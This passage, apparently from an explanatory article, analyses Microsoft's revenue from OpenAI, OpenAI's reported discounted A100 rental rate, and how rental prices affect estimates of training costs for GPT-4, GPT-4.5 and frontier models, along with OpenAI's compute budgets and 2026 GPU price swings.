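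Microsoft now discloses its revenue from OpenAI, which was $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, including the revenue share. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of that revenue, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to about 25%. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales for the year, as quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *Microsoft disclosures suggest OpenAI sales account for around 70%* (2026). The estimate assumes that Microsoft's AI business kept growing at the 123% a year that Microsoft reported for the quarter to March. In the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

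The annual report's note on OpenAI gives no hourly price, chip count or margin. It also combines the cloud bills with the revenue share, which carries almost no costs for Microsoft, so the margin is harder to estimate. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in spring 2026, according to Om.co, and 20% of that is $5 billion, so the revenue share could be as much as a fifth of the $24.1 billion. Malik expects a preferential GPU rate to reduce Azure's overall margin as OpenAI's purchases grow, but this can't be checked against the published figures.

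Microsoft's spending has been much larger than its revenue from OpenAI so far. Wetter testified in May 2026 that the partnership would have cost Microsoft more than $100 billion by the end of June, including the investments, the construction of infrastructure and the cost of hosting OpenAI's computing. The Information estimates that Microsoft has earned more than $30 billion from services related to OpenAI's technology. That is more than double the $13 billion it agreed to invest, but less than a third of Wetter's total if it falls near the low end of the estimate. (The $9.5 billion that Wetter gave for total revenue must cover an earlier period or a narrower category, since Microsoft recorded two and a half times as much in fiscal 2026 alone.)

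Microsoft hasn't necessarily lost money, because it can keep renting out the data centres and servers, and its stake in OpenAI has risen in value by far more than it cost. The Miami Herald reports that Nadella testified that Microsoft had aimed for a $92 billion return on its early investments. By October 2025, the stake was already worth about $135 billion.

So far, the stake has been worth more to Microsoft than the Azure revenue, contrary to Hood's forecast. OpenAI has since abandoned the profit cap on which Hood based the comparison, and most of the $250 billion in purchases is still to come. Microsoft would need a margin of 54% to make $135 billion from the full $250 billion. The Next Platform estimates Azure's overall operating margin at 44%, and the estimated margin on an A100 at $1.30 an hour is about 11%.

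## What the rate implies for training costs and forecasts

AI developers rarely publish what it costs to train a model, so outside researchers estimate it, often by multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price. If OpenAI paid $1.30 an hour for an A100, an estimate based on Azure's list price of $3.40 is 2.6 times too high. The choice of price affects estimates of a single model's cost much more than estimates of how fast costs are growing.

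### Two ways to estimate the cost

Cottier and colleagues used both of the main methods in their 2024 study, which covers models published up to the end of 2023. The cloud-price method is a single multiplication:

cost = price per GPU-hour × GPU-hours

The rental price already includes energy and networking, as well as the cloud company's profit.

The amortised-cost method starts from the purchase price of the hardware. A company can keep using its chips after it has trained a model, so the method counts only the value that the chips lose during the run, plus the energy they use:

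hardware cost = value per chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Dividing by 8,760 converts GPU-hours into GPU-years. The 0.32 is the annual rate at which a chip loses value as newer GPUs offer more computing for the money. It is an approximation for short runs; over a full year the loss is about 28%, because each month's loss applies to a smaller remaining value.

The cloud-price estimates came out about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues had expected this, since most large developers own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. They tried to allow for private discounts by using the three-year commitment price by default, because quotes they had requested from cloud companies suggested that it was closest to what a developer would really pay, even on a shorter contract. For OpenAI's models, they used Azure's prices from around the time OpenAI would have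 obtained the hardware. They still warned that public prices are less reliable for a single model if its developer has a special partnership with a cloud company, as OpenAI had.

The default seems to have worked well in OpenAI's case. Azure's three-year prices for a 40 GB A100, $1.36 and $1.70, are much closer to the reported rate than its list price is. The reported rate can't have influenced the choice of default, because *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study in June, a month before The Information's article appeared.

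Neither method is very accurate for a single model. The study checked both against BLOOM, a language model that an international research project trained in about 1.16 million A100-hours. The project's budget and energy records imply a cost of about $1.2 million. The cloud-price estimate was $1.99 million, or $1.71 an hour, and the amortised estimate was $0.8 million. For OPT-175B, a model from Meta, both estimates were too low. The training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million from cloud prices and $0.7 million from amortisation.

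### What GPT-4 cost

The best-known details of GPT-4's training come from Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a SemiAnalysis report for paying subscribers. The details soon leaked. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reproduces them, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Taking the middle of the range gives:

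25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours = 57 million GPU-hours

According to the leak, the training took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, and OpenAI ran the chips at 32% to 36% of their peak speed. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so at 34% of that speed the training would take 56 million GPU-hours. The leaked figures are therefore consistent with one another, but because they come from the same source, the same error could affect them all.

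| Estimate for GPT-4 | Cost | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Rental at $1.00 per A100-hour | $57 million | Final training run |
| Rental at $1.30 | $74 million | Final training run |
| Rental at $3.40, Azure's list price | $194 million | Final training run |
| Amortised cost, from Cottier and colleagues | $40 million | Hardware's loss of value and energy in the final run |
| Amortised hardware cost of development, from the same study | $90 million | Experiments and final run, without staff |
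| Purchase of the hardware, from the same study | $800 million | Chips, servers and networking, which OpenAI or Microsoft could use again |

SemiAnalysis put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $63 million, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). That estimate assumes about $1 per A100-hour and slightly more hours than the leaked chip count and duration imply. *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) gives $224 million for the same training run, based on 57 million hours at $3.93 per hour. The second estimate is 3.6 times the first, almost entirely because of the higher hourly price.

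The $40 million follows roughly from the study's inputs. An installed A100 cost about $30,600. The study assumes that customers received their first A100s around August 2020, and GPT-4's training probably began in May 2022, by which time each chip would have lost 43% of its value, leaving about $17,400. Over 57 million GPU-hours, the formula gives a further loss of $36 million to $37 million, and energy probably accounts for most of the rest of the $40 million. The total works out to about 70 cents per GPU-hour, a little over half of what OpenAI reportedly paid, but it excludes the cost of the data-centre building and the staff who run it.

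Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. At $1.30 an hour, the final run alone would have cost less than that. But Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the computing to develop GPT-4 would have cost $163 million at $1.30 an hour, excluding salaries. Altman's remark is consistent with this figure, but also with the cost of the final run alone at list price, so it doesn't establish which price OpenAI paid.

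GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, almost two years before The Information reported the rate, and OpenAI may have paid a different price then. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* used about $1.50 per A100-hour as a baseline for large clusters and noted that some companies had better deals. At $1.50 per A100-hour, GPT-4's final training run would have cost $86 million.

The amount of computing used to train GPT-4 is even less certain than the price. *Compute-intensive models*, a database from Epoch AI, labels its estimate "speculative" and gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At 34% of peak speed, that is 21 million to 115 million GPU-hours. At $1.30 per GPU-hour, the cost would be $28 million to $150 million, a fivefold range that would remain even if the contract price were known exactly.

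### How much computing $3 billion buys

The rate also affects estimates of how much computing a budget can buy. The table assumes that OpenAI spent all of its forecast $3 billion training budget for 2024 on A100s and ran them at 40% of their peak speed.

| Price per A100-hour | A100-hours for $3 billion | Operations | Training runs the size of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 2.3 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 49 |
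| $3.40 | 0.88 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 19 |

A forecaster who used the list price would have concluded that OpenAI could afford well under half as much computing as it really could. This is the opposite of the GPT-4 error, because too high a price leads forecasters to overestimate the cost of a known training run but underestimate how much computing a known budget can buy.

Both rows overstate the computing in one respect, because the $3 billion included payments for data. Each $100 million spent on data would have reduced the total by 77 million A100-hours at the discounted rate. But OpenAI also trained on H100s, which do more work per dollar. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second, so at $2 an hour and the same 40% of peak speed, $3 billion would buy about 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations. The type of chip matters about as much here as the discount on the A100.

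### Why a constant discount doesn't change the growth rate

Suppose OpenAI always paid 40% of the public price. An estimate at public prices would then be 2.5 times too high in every year, but it would show the correct rate of growth, since the same error appears at the start and at the end. A discount that changes over time does distort the growth rate:

true growth = measured growth × (share of public price paid at the end ÷ share paid at the start)^(1 ÷ years)

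OpenAI's discounts give an idea of how much a shrinking discount can affect estimates of cost growth. OpenAI paid about 21% of Azure's list price in its 2016 deal and reportedly 38% in 2024. Spread over eight years, that increase adds about 8% to each year's growth factor, so costs that seemed to grow 2.5-fold a year at list prices would actually have grown 2.7-fold. If the discount had shrunk by that much in only two years, actual growth would have been 3.4-fold a year.

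Cottier and colleagues found that cloud-price estimates for the largest models grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.1. The eight-year distortion would fall well within that interval. Their amortised estimates, which don't depend on rental prices, grew 2.4-fold a year. Errors about OpenAI's discount are therefore unlikely to change the long-run trend much, but they could distort a trend based on two or three recent models.

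### OpenAI's spending in 2024 and the cost of GPT-4.5

Epoch AI used reported spending to work out how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024. OpenAI's reported costs were $1.8 billion for inference, $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. It combines training and research into $5 billion for research and development because it is unclear how OpenAI distinguishes them. These figures exclude what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

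Only a small part of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The largest of these runs was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI gives a range for each input, with a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

| GPT-4.5's final training run | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
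| Cost (calculated) | $130 million | $1.19 billion |

Both totals are extreme, because the three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. Values near the middle of each range, about 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 an hour, give $390 million, or about 8% of the $5 billion. Even the highest total would be less than a quarter of that, and GPT-4o, the main model that OpenAI released that year, probably cost less than $100 million. Most of the money must have paid for experiments, smaller models and work that OpenAI never released. Multiplying the chip-hours of a final training run by even an accurate rental price is therefore a poor way to estimate the cost of running a laboratory like OpenAI.

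Epoch AI chose its price range for GPT-4.5 to match a general market rate of about $2 per H100-hour and did not use the reported A100 rate of $1.30 per hour. An H100 at twice that A100 rate would cost $2.60 per hour, which is within Epoch AI's range but above the market rate.

### The forecast of a $1 billion training run

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They extrapolated from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023, using a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. The forecast is for amortised cost, so a model that met it would probably cost closer to $2 billion at cloud prices.

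By early 2025 costs were on or ahead of this path. Epoch AI's database puts the training of Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, that takes about 325 million H100-hours, worth $650 million at $2 an hour. Half of this, as a rough guess at the amortised cost, is $325 million. The trend predicted about $215 million for that date. (The geophysics paper puts Grok-3 at $1.2 billion, but its figures don't add up. It lists 100,000 chips for 50 days, which is 120 million GPU-hours, and then charges for 288 million.)

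Data centres have since grown large enough for much bigger runs. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. A single run using the whole site for that long would cost about $2 billion at $2 per H100-hour, or roughly $1 billion amortised, though newer chips would reduce this. Lee published the calculation in December 2025, a year before the forecast date. It shows that a run of this size was possible, but doesn't establish whether any company carried one out.

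The forecast has probably come true, though it can't be checked directly because developers have not published costs for their latest models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing that year, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (新浪网, 2026). A $2 billion training run would take only 4% of that. Brockman put the 2017 figure at about $30 million, so OpenAI's total computing costs have grown about 2.3-fold a year, close to the trend for single models.

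### Prices and budgets in 2026

OpenAI's spending plans have also grown during the year. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, put the figure at a reported $750 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a company presentation from the same month that puts computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan points out that the categories may differ, so part of the increase might come from including infrastructure.

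These budgets are hard to convert into amounts of computing because GPU rental prices have changed sharply. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by IntuitionLabs. SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Great GPU Shortage*, which introduced a public version of this price index, that even this increase understated how tight the market was. By mid-October the actual transaction price was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The market then reversed, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks.

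Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent for an H100 rose by almost 40%, although the chip was more than three years old. A training cost estimate for a 2026 model could therefore be far off even without any private discount. The rise is also a problem for the amortised-cost method, which assumes that chips steadily lose value.

The A100 rate has little bearing on these prices. If an H100 does the work of two or three A100s, the October transaction price equals $0.91 to $1.37 per A100-equivalent. The A100 rate, a large discount from Azure's list price in 2024, would be an ordinary or rather high price for the same work today.

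Even an up-to-date Azure rate would cover only part of OpenAI's computing, since the company now rents from several clouds. Azure is probably still the largest supplier, because Microsoft took in about $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, including the revenue share, and Brockman's $50 billion averages $12.5 billion a quarter. But suppliers have different mixes of chips and different contract terms, so OpenAI's average price changes when it moves work between them.

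Some of the new capacity may not have a comparable hourly price. Stan reports that partners are financing much of OpenAI's expansion, which is how its planned spending could rise while its projected cash losses for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. When a partner pays for a data centre up front, its charge to OpenAI has to cover its borrowing costs and risk as well as the chips. Two suppliers could therefore charge different rates for identical GPUs because one financed more of the construction.
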